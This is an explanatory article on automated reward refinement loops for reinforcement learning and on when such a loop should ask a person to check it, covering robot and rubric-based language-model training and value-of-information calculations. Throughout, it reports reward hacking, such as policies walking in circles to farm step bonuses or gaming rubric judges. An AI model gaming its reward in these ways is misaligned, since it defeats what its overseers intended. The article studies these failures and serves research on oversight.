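# When an automated reward refinement loop should stop and ask a human

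## How the loop works and where a person can enter it

In an automated reward refinement loop, an AI model writes the scoring rule for another AI system's training, trains the system on that rule, judges the resulting behaviour and rewrites the rule, with little or no human help. Researchers built the first such loops for simulated robots, and developers now use a similar loop to train language models. The loop saves expert labour, but its errors can go unnoticed because a model often both writes the rule and grades the results. Whoever runs the loop therefore has to decide when a person should check it.

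The scoring rule is used in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. At each step the system observes its situation (such as the angles of a robot's joints), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the system being trained, usually a neural network that turns situations into actions. In a training run the policy acts in a simulator, often for a million steps or more, while a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. A rollout is one recorded attempt at the task, which a person can watch as a short video.

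Writing a good reward is hard. For a robot arm that should press a button, the obvious reward is 1 when the button goes down and 0 otherwise, but an untrained arm hardly ever hits the button by accident, so the learning algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add partial credit, for instance for moving the hand closer, and each such term is a guess about what will help. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies trained on twelve tabletop tasks with only a success flag as the reward had a 17% success rate, against 74% with the benchmark's handwritten partial credit. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called the results suboptimal.

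### One turn of the loop

Eureka and the system presented in *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave the loop its present form in the autumn of 2023. Both papers appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2024. Earlier evolutionary searches mostly tuned parameters inside templates that people had written. Eureka and Text2Reward instead had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write the reward as new program code. Later systems have changed parts of the loop but follow the same cycle. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces the BIRD benchmark, fits fourteen published methods into one loop and documents a real iteration of Eureka on the button-pressing task.

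The iteration began with the language model generating eight candidate rewards from a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without its built-in reward. (The original Eureka generated sixteen at a time.) Such a reward is typically a weighted sum of a few terms, which in this run had names such as "reach", "press" and "center".

All eight candidates then passed screening. BIRD's standard screen requires only that the code run for one step in the environment and return finite numbers. Text2Reward sends error messages back to the language model until the code runs, which cut its error rate from 10% to near zero. Other methods also try to judge quality before training, for example by checking that a candidate scores stored successes above stored failures. Such checks may not catch much. During BIRD's development, the researchers tested whether each candidate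 rewarded an expert demonstration more than random behaviour, and the test rejected none of roughly 600 candidates.

Most of the money goes to training. All eight rewards looked fine as code, and each was used to train a separate policy for one million steps. In evaluation, the best policy, trained on reward A, pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst, trained on reward H, in 0%.

At the selection stage, Eureka keeps only the best candidate, so it kept A and discarded the other seven. Some successors are less greedy. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) maintains several populations of rewards and lets the language model combine parents. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stores every attempt in a search tree so that a weak early reward can still lead to a strong later one.

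In the last stage, revision, Eureka gave the language model a record of how each component of reward A had changed during training, and the model rewrote A into a new version, A′. The standard prompt includes rules of thumb for reading that record. If a component's value hardly changes, training cannot optimise it as written, and the model should rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. If a component is much larger than the others, the model should rescale it. If success rates stay near zero, it should rewrite the whole reward. When Ma and colleagues withheld these statistics and supplied only the task score, average normalised performance on one of their two benchmark suites fell by 28.6%. But the statistics describe the progress of training, and two policies with similar numbers can move in quite different ways.

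### The same cycle with a rubric

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as its situation and the response as its action. In mathematics or programming, software can often check the response and pay out a reward. No such checker exists for medical advice. Developers therefore write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and use a second language model as a judge that checks the response against each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for every prompt, working from a reference answer. The reward is a normalised weighted score:

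$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and *w*ₖ the weight of criterion *k*. The verdict *s*ₖ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion satisfied and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 when the weights are positive, so rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has three criteria. The criteria are invented, but the weights below are the ones Gunjal and colleagues gave to criteria labelled essential, important and optional.

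| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to seek emergency care | 1.0 | 1 |
| Names the warning signs of a heart attack | 0.7 | 0 |
| Avoids medical jargon | 0.3 | 1 |

The response's reward is (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. In training, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt (sixteen in *Rubrics as Rewards*), the judge scores each one, and the learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

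The weighted sum is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), although the weights may come from a designer, from data on people's preferences or from adjustment during training. It is not obviously the best choice, since Gunjal and colleagues got stronger results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. However, that rating is harder to break down into its parts.

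Rubrics go through the other stages too. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a screening step that repairs defects in a rubric before training starts. For revision, *CARE* (2026) distinguishes a criterion with a loophole, which needs rewriting, from a rubric that fails to cover new misbehaviour, which needs an extra constraint. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to rewrite and reweight criteria while keeping the original rubric's requirements. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system that keeps adding negative rules as the policy discovers exploits.

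Eureka keeps the robot's reward fixed for a whole training run and revises it afterwards, so there is a natural point between runs to ask a person. These rubric systems revise the rubric while the policy is still learning, so a question either interrupts the run or comes while the policy keeps training on a rubric that may be wrong. *CARE* describes fresh human feedback as the standard remedy when a learned reward no longer suits the policy, but collecting it is slow and costly, so *CARE* uses automatic rubric updates instead.

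### What the scores stand for

The intended objective is everything the designer wants from the policy, including what nobody wrote down. The proxy reward is the score that training raises, such as the sum of reach, press and center terms or the 0.65 above. A reference reward is a separate, more trusted score used to check the proxy. In robotics, it is usually the reward that comes with the environment. For rubrics, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of three leading models from different families and treats it as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". The same caution applies in robotics, where human raters judged that some policies with high reference rewards moved unnaturally.

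Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without serving the intended objective. *RubricArmor*, following a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, uses the term more strictly, only for cases in which the intended objective gets worse as the proxy improves. The wider sense suits a refinement loop better, because the reward also needs replacing when a policy raises the proxy with no effect on the intended objective.

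The chest-pain rubric can fail in two ways. The judge might credit a vague mention of "other symptoms" as naming the warning signs, which raises the score from 0.65 to 1.0 even though the response is no better. Or the response might satisfy all three criteria and add a dangerous claim about drug doses, which no criterion penalises. Mahmoud and colleagues separate these cases because they need different checks. A better judge with the same rubric can catch the false credit, but it will still give the dangerous response full marks. Only an assessment from outside the rubric can reveal that problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that after rubric training, appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a measure based on physicians' criteria that the training never used.

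### Benchmark scores and judges

The original statement of the reward design problem, from Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009, keeps the reward apart from the designer's own measure of success. In later notation, the aim is to find

$$R^{*}\in\arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\right]$$

where 𝒜(*R*) is the policy that training under reward *R* produces and *F* is the score the designer gives that policy. Published loops differ in where *F* comes from. Eureka uses a benchmark score, a measure of task success written in advance by the people who built the test. Other loops have no access to one and rely on a judge.

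Hazra and colleagues object that the first arrangement assumes the hard part is already done, because anyone able to write a good measure of success could have written a good reward just as easily. This objection is persuasive for driving, their main example, but much weaker for pressing a button, where success is trivial to detect and the hard part is designing partial credit that guides an untrained arm to the button. The 17% success rate with success flags alone supports this.

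A benchmark score can also be correct but too narrow. Lee and colleagues told a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward produced a robot that threw the package. Their own system, RDA, uses a judge that reads images. It splits the instruction into subtasks, watches the rollouts and returns a score and a written reason for each subtask. Within two iterations, RDA's policy delivered the package every time, but it did so by leaning on the package with its torso and scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. The judge reported the weak hand contact, and the language model changed the reward so that it rewarded forward motion only when both hands were touching the box. The score rose to 0.68, against 0.28 for Eureka. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, assigned those alignment scores, so they show that two models agreed but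 not whether people would have.

Training pushes up the candidate reward, and the search pushes up whatever score is used to rank the candidates by keeping those that score highest. A full Eureka search ranks eighty candidates, sixteen in each of five rounds, and any of them could win because of an error in the ranking score. Once that score has been used to choose the winner, it is a poor independent check on the result.

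### Where a person can enter

A person can first enter the loop at the task description. Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot, the Ant, to "lie down", without specifying which way up. After seeing the trained policy, a user replied that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next reward corrected the posture. More training could not have resolved the ambiguity, because both postures satisfied the instruction. Asking the user before training would have avoided a training run, but somebody would have had to spot the ambiguity without a video.

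People can compare behaviours once there are rollouts. In *REvolve*, evaluators watch pairs of driving clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or declare a tie. An Elo system, which ranks chess players from their results, turns these choices into the score used for selection. Evaluators also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work, and this feedback goes into the prompt for the next reward.

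A person can also step in at the revision stage, either to write the correction or to approve one. Eureka tested the first option on a running humanoid by replacing the automatic statistics with a person's informal comments. The resulting policy ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 outside viewers preferred it to the policy from the fully automatic loop. Neither Eureka nor Text2Reward requires a person to approve an edit before using it. Approval would sometimes be quick. The package fix, for example, multiplies the forward-motion term by a measure of two-handed contact. But the reviewer would have to read code, whereas Text2Reward's users need only the video and the learning curve.

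The judge needs checking as well. A person can regrade a sample of its verdicts or look at the evidence it was given. For example, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a judge had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome.

The last point where a person can enter the loop is acceptance of the final policy, when somebody watches it before it is used. A person who had read the instruction would probably reject the leaning humanoid within seconds, whatever its success rate, but only after the whole search had been run.

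### Continuing, asking and ending

After each iteration, the loop can take one of three easily confused actions. It can continue with another round of candidates without human input, pause until a reviewer answers a query, or end the search and return the best reward so far.

Published stopping rules nearly all concern the last of these. Eureka and RDA each run for five iterations. Gao and colleagues stop at an iteration limit or when the search converges early. A flat score is a fair reason to end, since more rounds under the same ranking score are unlikely to help much, but it doesn't show whether the score measures the right thing. In the package task, for example, a rule that ended the search at full task success would have returned the leaning robot. The loop can also continue after asking a person. The Ant's user answered in one sentence, and the loop went on to train a new policy.

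Text2Reward's interactive version requests human feedback after every training cycle, whether or not anything looks wrong. *REvolve* collects it in every generation and ends after a set number of generations, or once a reward's rating matches that of human driving. Both systems request feedback on a schedule, and neither has a rule for deciding whether the next batch of videos is worth an evaluator's time.

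## Sorting faults the loop can repair from faults that need a person

When the loop finds a fault, it should first check whether more search, more training or a better judge could repair it. If so, the loop should try that before asking a person, unless the attempt would cost more than the reviewer's time. Scheduled requests for feedback use a person's time on faults that the loop could have repaired alone.

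Whether the loop can repair a fault depends on what it can check. Suppose no candidate reward gets a robot arm to press its button. The success flag records the failure, and the loop can write another reward, train on it and see whether the success rate rises, so a person would add little. The Ant that had to "lie down" did need a person, because no score available to the loop could show which posture the user wanted.

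Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give a general reason why such gaps exist. They treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind. A reward written for one kind of terrain may be a poor guide to what the designer would want on another. Their method infers the true objective from the written reward and the setting it was written for, then plans risk-averse behaviour in new settings. A robot that can avoid unfamiliar terrain can act cautiously instead of asking a human, but caution doesn't determine which posture the designer wants for the Ant.

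Language models also encode a good deal about what people usually want, so loops that use better models will need less human input. RDA's judge detected without human help that the humanoid was leaning on the package. This general knowledge works best where most people would want the same thing.

### Repairs that a success flag can check

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested how far a loop can get alone when it has a reliable success flag. Their main tasks are small grid worlds such as DoorKey-8×8, where an agent that sees only nearby cells must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The environment gives a reward only at the goal, so Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, writes bonuses for the earlier steps. The loop trains a policy for 500 episodes as a probe, diagnoses the result and asks the model for a rewrite, up to three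 times. The final reward is then used in a full run of 3,000 episodes.

The diagnosis comes from fixed rules:

- Mean reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 0.2 sets off a warning of reward hacking.
- Mean reward and success rate both below 0.1 mean that the bonuses are too weak.
- A success rate stuck between 0.1 and 0.7 after more than 1,000 episodes means that learning has stalled. This rule never fired in the 500-episode probes.
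- A success rate of at least 0.95 ends the refinement.

One of the generated rewards shows why high reward with low success is suspicious. It gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 26 steps took an episode past 0.5. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. Of the 49 refined rewards they labelled, 23 had flooding and 17 had the other common fault, a misreading of the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

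In one run, the model's first reward gave 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The probe succeeded in 29% of episodes. The model removed the per-step bonus and success rose to 67%, then to 78% after another revision, and the final policy reached 99%. The explanation is less reliable than these results, because the paper lists a tracker of the agent's progress through each room among the key improvements, but the final code only stores the position and never rewards it. A reviewer who approved the edit from its description would have approved several lines that have no effect.

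Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what produced the gains. The table gives average success rates over ten runs, including those for KeyCorridor, a related task set in a corridor.

| Source of the reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt by the model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Rewrites with metrics only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Rewrites with metrics and a fixed list of failure types | 87.6% | 70.7% |
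| Rewrites with the full diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three independent attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Handwritten by people | 100.0% | 29.2% |

The one-attempt rewards reached only 57.9% and 54.8% even when they got as many episodes in total as the refined ones, so extra training does not explain the improvement. The fixed list of failure types seems to account for much of it. Adding live warnings to the list gained 10 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 16 on KeyCorridor, but both confidence intervals include zero. The list's apparent effect is encouraging for anyone short of reviewers, because people can write such a list once and reuse it in every run.

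The advantage over picking the best of three attempts is also too uncertain to count on. KeyCorridor results are particularly unstable, with smaller reruns at the same default settings averaging 71%, 55% and 53%. The study therefore shows that a loop can repair common coding faults without a person, but not that the alarms were necessary.

### When the alarm is wrong

The hacking rule failed badly on two locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah (a simulated runner) and Hopper (a simulated one-legged hopper), which give continuous reward for moving forward. These tasks have no success flag, so the software recorded a success rate of zero while mean reward was around 2,000. The rule flagged hacking in every iteration, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, the refined rewards produced a return of 525, compared with 882 for the environment's own reward with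 the same number of episodes.

Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares reward in the first and second halves of the probe. This ended the false warnings but gave no robust improvement. If the original rule had called a person, it would have done so every round for a nonexistent fault.

The alarm also seems to have misfired on KeyCorridor, where a success flag does exist. Switching it off raised success from 71% to 100% in a test with three runs per setting. One likely reason is that early progress resembles hacking. Under the refined DoorKey reward, for example, an agent that finds the key and opens the door earns 0.5 in bonuses, even if it has not yet learned to reach the goal.

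Longer probes helped distinguish these cases. Average success across three tasks rose from 62% with 300-episode probes to 96% with 800-episode probes, again with only three runs per task. It therefore makes sense to train a little longer after a hacking alarm before requesting a rewrite or a human review.

Even a well-tuned alarm is only as good as the success flag that somebody has supplied for it to compare with the proxy reward. A policy that exploits an error in that flag will raise both measures together. Rubric training has no such flag, and measures of exploitation there rely on stronger judges, which can also be wrong.

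### A bad reward or an unlucky training run

A low score doesn't always mean that the reward is bad. The same reward can produce a good policy from one random starting point and a poor one from another. Wang and colleagues separate the two sources of variation with a standard identity:

$$\mathrm{Var}(J)=\mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[J\mid f]\big)+\mathbb{E}_f\big(\mathrm{Var}[J\mid f]\big)$$

Here *f* is the reward the language model happens to write and *J* is the performance of the trained policy. The first term measures how much average performance differs between rewards, and the second measures how much performance varies when the reward stays the same.

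They trained all 25 combinations of five rewards and five random seeds on each of four tasks, then estimated how much of the variance came from the reward and how much from the training seed. A residual covers the rest, including cases where a particular reward fails only with a particular seed.

On DoorKey-8×8, the reward accounted for 96% of the variance, with a 95% interval from 66% to 100%, so the sensible next step there is to rewrite the reward or draw more candidates. On Hopper, the reward accounted for only 7%, the seed for 30%, and the residual for 63%. A loop that rewrites Hopper's reward after one bad run may be reacting to noise, so it should first train the same reward again, with other seeds or for longer. Of the four tasks, only DoorKey-8×8 gave an estimate precise enough to act on. On KeyCorridor, for example, the variance divided about evenly between the reward and the residual,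 but the interval for the reward's share ran from 0% to 90%.

The full analysis needs 25 training runs per task, which is more than most loops could spare for a diagnosis. Retraining the leading reward two or three times would approximate it with fewer runs, though the study did not test this. The split also cannot show whether a person should step in. All 25 policies could reach the goal and still behave in a way the designer dislikes, because *J* reflects only what the success measure counts.

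### When the model's drafts disagree

Another possible trigger is the language model's own uncertainty about the reward code. Two systems measure it, and both do so by comparing drafts.

URDP, presented by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, asks the model for 16 rewards for the same task and checks how often each component recurs. In slightly simplified notation, the uncertainty of component *r* is

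$$U(r)=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\max(S_{\text{text}}(r,r_j),\,S_{\text{sem}}(r,r_j))>0.95\big]$$

where *K* is the number of drafts and *r*ⱼ is the closest match in draft *j*. The two similarity scores compare the wording of the code and its meaning. A component that appears in 12 of the 16 drafts gets an uncertainty of 0.25, and one that appears in a single draft gets about 0.94.

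URDP uses these scores to drop near-duplicate rewards before training and to split the simulation budget for tuning the weights. Yang and colleagues say uncertain rewards get more tuning, but their printed pseudocode divides the budget by the uncertainty score, which would give those rewards less. Across three benchmarks, URDP needed 52.4% as many simulation runs as Eureka to reach its best performance.

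Components scoring above 0.9 were often useful. They tended to be ones that human designers had not used, and policies got worse when the researchers removed them. URDP has something like a stopping rule. When the drafts' scores barely differ, the prompt recommends that the language model stop iterating and explore new combinations of terms, but no person sees this recommendation.

CoUR, described in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026), uses a simpler uncertainty score, one minus the larger of the two similarities. The language model writes alternatives for the most uncertain components, and the most consistent version goes into the reward. CoUR also prioritizes those components when it tunes weights. The uncertainty step reduced the number of training iterations by 20% on average. Mo treats unusual components as ambiguities to remove,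 whereas Yang and colleagues found that they could be worth keeping.

Both systems use uncertainty only to decide which code to keep or rewrite and where to use simulation time, and neither ever asks a person. A high *U* would probably be a poor trigger for a query. Two drafts can use different code to encourage the same behaviour, which gives a person nothing to decide. Drafts can also agree on the same mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest that picking the best of three attempts did worse on KeyCorridor because independent attempts often shared the same flaw. A better trigger might be disagreement about the intended behaviour, such as drafts that reward the Ant for different postures.

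### What more search can and cannot fix

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the best evidence on how far search alone can go. It compares six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Five of them, including Eureka, RDA and REvolve, trained eight rewards in each of five iterations, and the sixth used about a tenth as much training. REvolve, automated here by replacing human preferences with benchmark scores, performed best on three of the four groups of tasks. Otherwise no method consistently beat another. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as showing the model more of its history, and only four clearly helped.

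Further iterations brought diminishing returns. According to the researchers, this is because later rounds mainly adjust a reward's weights and seldom change its structure. They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward written by the benchmark's designers. They used a distance called EPIC, which is 0 when two rewards have the same optimal policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. Across 40 combinations of method and task on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in only one and rose in ten. Distance from the reference reward did not predict the policy's score, so this drift isn't a fault in itself, but it does mean that a loop can improve its results without getting closer to the reference reward.

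More rounds are still worthwhile on tasks the loop has not solved. When the researchers limited Eureka to 16 candidates, the number of rounds made little difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks, but on the other three, generating all 16 in a single round gave the worst results. Better search methods are also available. A version of RDA with five simple changes clearly outperformed the original without access to the benchmark score. But when people watched videos of the assistive and humanoid tasks, they found none of the methods, including that one, consistently successful and natural.

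### What two human raters saw

Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated every clip for completion (whether the robot had done the task) and most clips for naturalness (whether it had done the task in the way they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With a rank correlation of 1, the ratings and the benchmark scores would put the clips in the same order.

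| Tasks | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax (assistive care) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench are both low, but for opposite reasons. On Assistax, people scored the policies higher than the benchmark did. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the right place. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A reviewer with only a video could easily miss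 that, but the simulator can measure the force directly. A person should decide how much force is acceptable, and software can then check every rollout.

On HumanoidBench, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their way forward. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. The reference reward was therefore at fault, and any search that uses it to choose a winner will keep selecting such behaviour.

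Video is enough to reveal this problem, but spotting it may not require a person. The study did not use an AI judge to assess naturalness, and one told to look for a normal gait might well reject backward hopping. A person still has to decide that gait matters, but could do so once per task rather than in every iteration.

The study tested Claude Opus 5 as a judge of completion. On high-scoring policies, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. A loop that relies on such a judge would have the least reliable scores when choosing between its best policies. However, the researchers measured these errors against the benchmark score, which is doubtful on HumanoidBench.

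Human inspection also exposed problems that no score had flagged. The researchers found the camera views that hid the outcome and rendered those clips again. They also found incorrect task descriptions, which would have led even a stronger judge to score the robot against the wrong task. These are the best cases for human review, since one correction fixes every later score.

The study is too small to support precise numbers. Both raters were authors who knew the tasks and the purpose of the study. They both rated only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, and their ratings correlated at 0.83 and 0.54, respectively. The HumanoidBench results come from just two tasks. The researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, so the sample can't show how common these failures are. A few raters are enough to identify an obvious failure such as hopping backwards instead of walking, but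 the correlations could easily change with a larger group.

### Human designers make these mistakes too

A person can't always repair a reward just by rewriting it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a simple grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

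Even so, 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy did not do the intended task. Booth and colleagues trace some of these errors to the experts' tendency to treat the reward as a grade for each situation, while the learning algorithm maximises the total over time. For example, a designer might reward drinking generously because it is a sensible step towards eating. But if the reward for being hungry and not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for being fed, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

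The study also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their rewards, meaning that a reward worked well with the learning algorithm and settings they had chosen, but another reward would have done better across a wider range. Automated loops probably have the same weakness when they test every candidate with a single algorithm. A person watching videos wouldn't detect this overfitting, but retraining with the same reward under other settings would reveal it and needs only computing time.

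People tune rewards better when they have the right evidence. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft. An expert had already chosen the better landing in each of a set of paired clips, and the practitioners tried to find weights that matched those choices. All 11 could see how much reward their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw an alignment score. When there are no ties, this score is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree minus the number on which they disagree, all divided by the total number of pairs. Weights that match the expert on 12 of 15 pairs score (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6.

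Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when participants had the score and 20% when they did not. With so few participants, the size of the gap is very uncertain, but the result suggests that people can know which landing is better and still find it hard to choose the weights. Tuning was also slow, and even participants with the score made an average of 44 adjustments each. A loop should therefore ask its reviewer to judge behaviour or clarify the goal, and leave setting the weights to software.

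### Who can settle each fault

The table sorts the main faults by who or what can resolve them. For entries marked "inference", no study has tested that way of resolving the fault inside a reward refinement loop.

| Fault | Who or what can settle it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step bonuses swamp the task reward | The loop, if it has a correct success flag | Wang and colleagues, on grid worlds |
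| The reward code misreads the environment | The loop, if it has a correct success flag | Wang and colleagues, on grid worlds |
| Training was too short or unlucky | Longer training or more seeds | Wang and colleagues, for longer training on Hopper; inference for more seeds |
| The reward suits only one learning algorithm | Retraining with other algorithms and settings | Inference from Booth and colleagues |
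| Success depends on something video does not show, such as force | Simulator readings, once a person has set the limit | Inference from the Assistax clips |
| The camera view hides the outcome | A person to notice it, then new video | *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* |
| The task description is wrong | The person who set the task | Inference from errors found during the BIRD study |
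| The instruction allows several behaviours | The person who set the task | The Ant's "lie down" in Text2Reward |
| The reference reward pays for the wrong behaviour | A person watching rollouts, or possibly a judge told what to look for | Two raters on HumanoidBench; inference for the judge |
| The style of movement matters but nobody specified it | The person who set the task, since other raters may disagree | Inference from the two raters' naturalness scores |

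## Working out what an answer would be worth

Even when only a person can resolve a fault, the answer may be worth less than the time it takes. Decision theory measures an answer's worth by the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after the answer instead of before it. The method comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's paper "Information Value Theory" (1966). To use it, a loop needs a probability for each possibility, a payoff for each outcome and an estimate of how often the reviewer is right.

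### Perfect and imperfect answers

For the Ant that had to "lie down", the loop might have two candidate rewards. Reward A trains the robot to lie one way up, and reward B the other way up. The loop gives A a probability of 0.7 of fitting the user's intent, and B 0.3. The right choice is worth 100 points and the wrong one 0. The points could be money or hours, as long as the reviewer's time is valued in the same unit.

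Without asking, the loop should choose A, which is worth 70 on average. If the user always answered correctly, the loop would always choose correctly and get 100, so a perfect answer is worth 30. This is the expected value of perfect information:

$$\text{EVPI}=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\max_a U(a,\theta)\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[U(a,\theta)\big]$$

Here *θ* is the unknown fact (which posture the user wants), *a* is the action and *U* is the payoff. The loop chooses *a* with *θ* known in the first term and unknown in the second.

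Now suppose the reviewer is right 90% of the time, whichever reward fits. The reviewer will name A in 66% of cases and B in 34%. If the answer is A, the probability that A fits rises from 0.70 to 0.95. If the answer is B, it falls to 0.21 and the loop should switch. Following the reviewer gives the right choice 90% of the time, so the answer is worth 90 − 70 = 20. The general formula is the expected value of sample information, where *y* is the answer:

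$$\text{EVSI}=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\theta)\mid y\big]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\theta)\big]$$

Lecture slides from Linköping University break this average down by answer. Each answer is worth the expected payoff of the best action given that answer, minus the expected payoff of the original plan given the same answer. In the example, an answer of A is worth nothing because the loop would have chosen A anyway. An answer of B is worth about 59 and comes up 34% of the time, which gives the average of 20.

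A reviewer who is right 70% of the time is worth nothing here, because an answer of B would lower the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.5, and switching to B would gain nothing. The 90% reviewer is also worth nothing if the loop starts with a probability of 0.95 for A, because that probability would still be 0.68 after the reviewer answered B. With these payoffs, a single answer has value only if the reviewer is more likely to be right than the loop's own first choice.

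The value of perfect information is easier to compute because it doesn't depend on the reviewer's accuracy. De Neufville explains in *Information Gathering as a Strategy*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that it is also the most any answer could be worth. At a probability of 0.95, even a perfect answer would be worth only 5, so the loop can skip any query that costs more than that without estimating the reviewer's accuracy.

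### The same doubt with higher stakes

Suppose the loop has now finished and must either release the policy trained on reward A or hold it back. The policy is acceptable with probability 0.95. Releasing it is worth 100 if it is acceptable and −1,000 if it is bad, and holding it back is worth 0.

If the loop doesn't ask, it should release the policy, which has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45. The 90% reviewer would approve 90% of acceptable policies and 10% of bad ones, so releasing only what the reviewer approves has an expected value of 85.5 − 5 = 80.5. The reviewer's answer is therefore worth 80.5 − 45 = 35.5. At the same level of doubt, the same reviewer's answer was worth nothing when a mistake only meant missing out on the 100.

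The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, with the same payoffs and reviewer.

| Probability that the policy is acceptable | Best action without asking | Value of a perfect answer | Value of the 90% reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Hold back | 50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | Hold back | 70 | 33 |
| 0.95 | Release | 50 | 35.5 |
| 0.99 | Release | 10 | 0 |

An answer has value only if it could change a decision that matters, so uncertainty alone is the wrong trigger. Uncertainty is greatest at 0.50, but the reviewer is worth nothing there. Even if the reviewer approved the policy, it would have a one in ten chance of being bad, so the loop should hold it back either way. A more accurate reviewer could help, but a single query to this one would not. A trigger based on uncertainty alone would send that query and might skip the one at 0.95, where the reviewer is worth more than in the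 other three cases.

Asking also has a cost, which *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates from the cost of the person's oversight. If the person trusts the AI's plan, the cost of asking brings no benefit. If the person steps in, the gain is the value of the correction minus both costs. At 0.95 in the release example, the reviewer approves 86% of the time, so the savings from the other 14% of queries must cover the cost of all of them. Each rejection saves about 254 on average, so if every query costs 20 in total, asking still gains an average of 15.5 per query.

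The same paper gives a reason to ask selectively. In one example, the AI privately knows whether its situation is harmless or harmful. If it asks only when the situation is harmful, the person can infer the danger from being asked and switch the system off. If it asks in both situations, the person can't tell which one it is from being asked and has to choose one response for both. Similarly, a reviewer who gets a query from every run can't tell which runs are harmful just from being asked.

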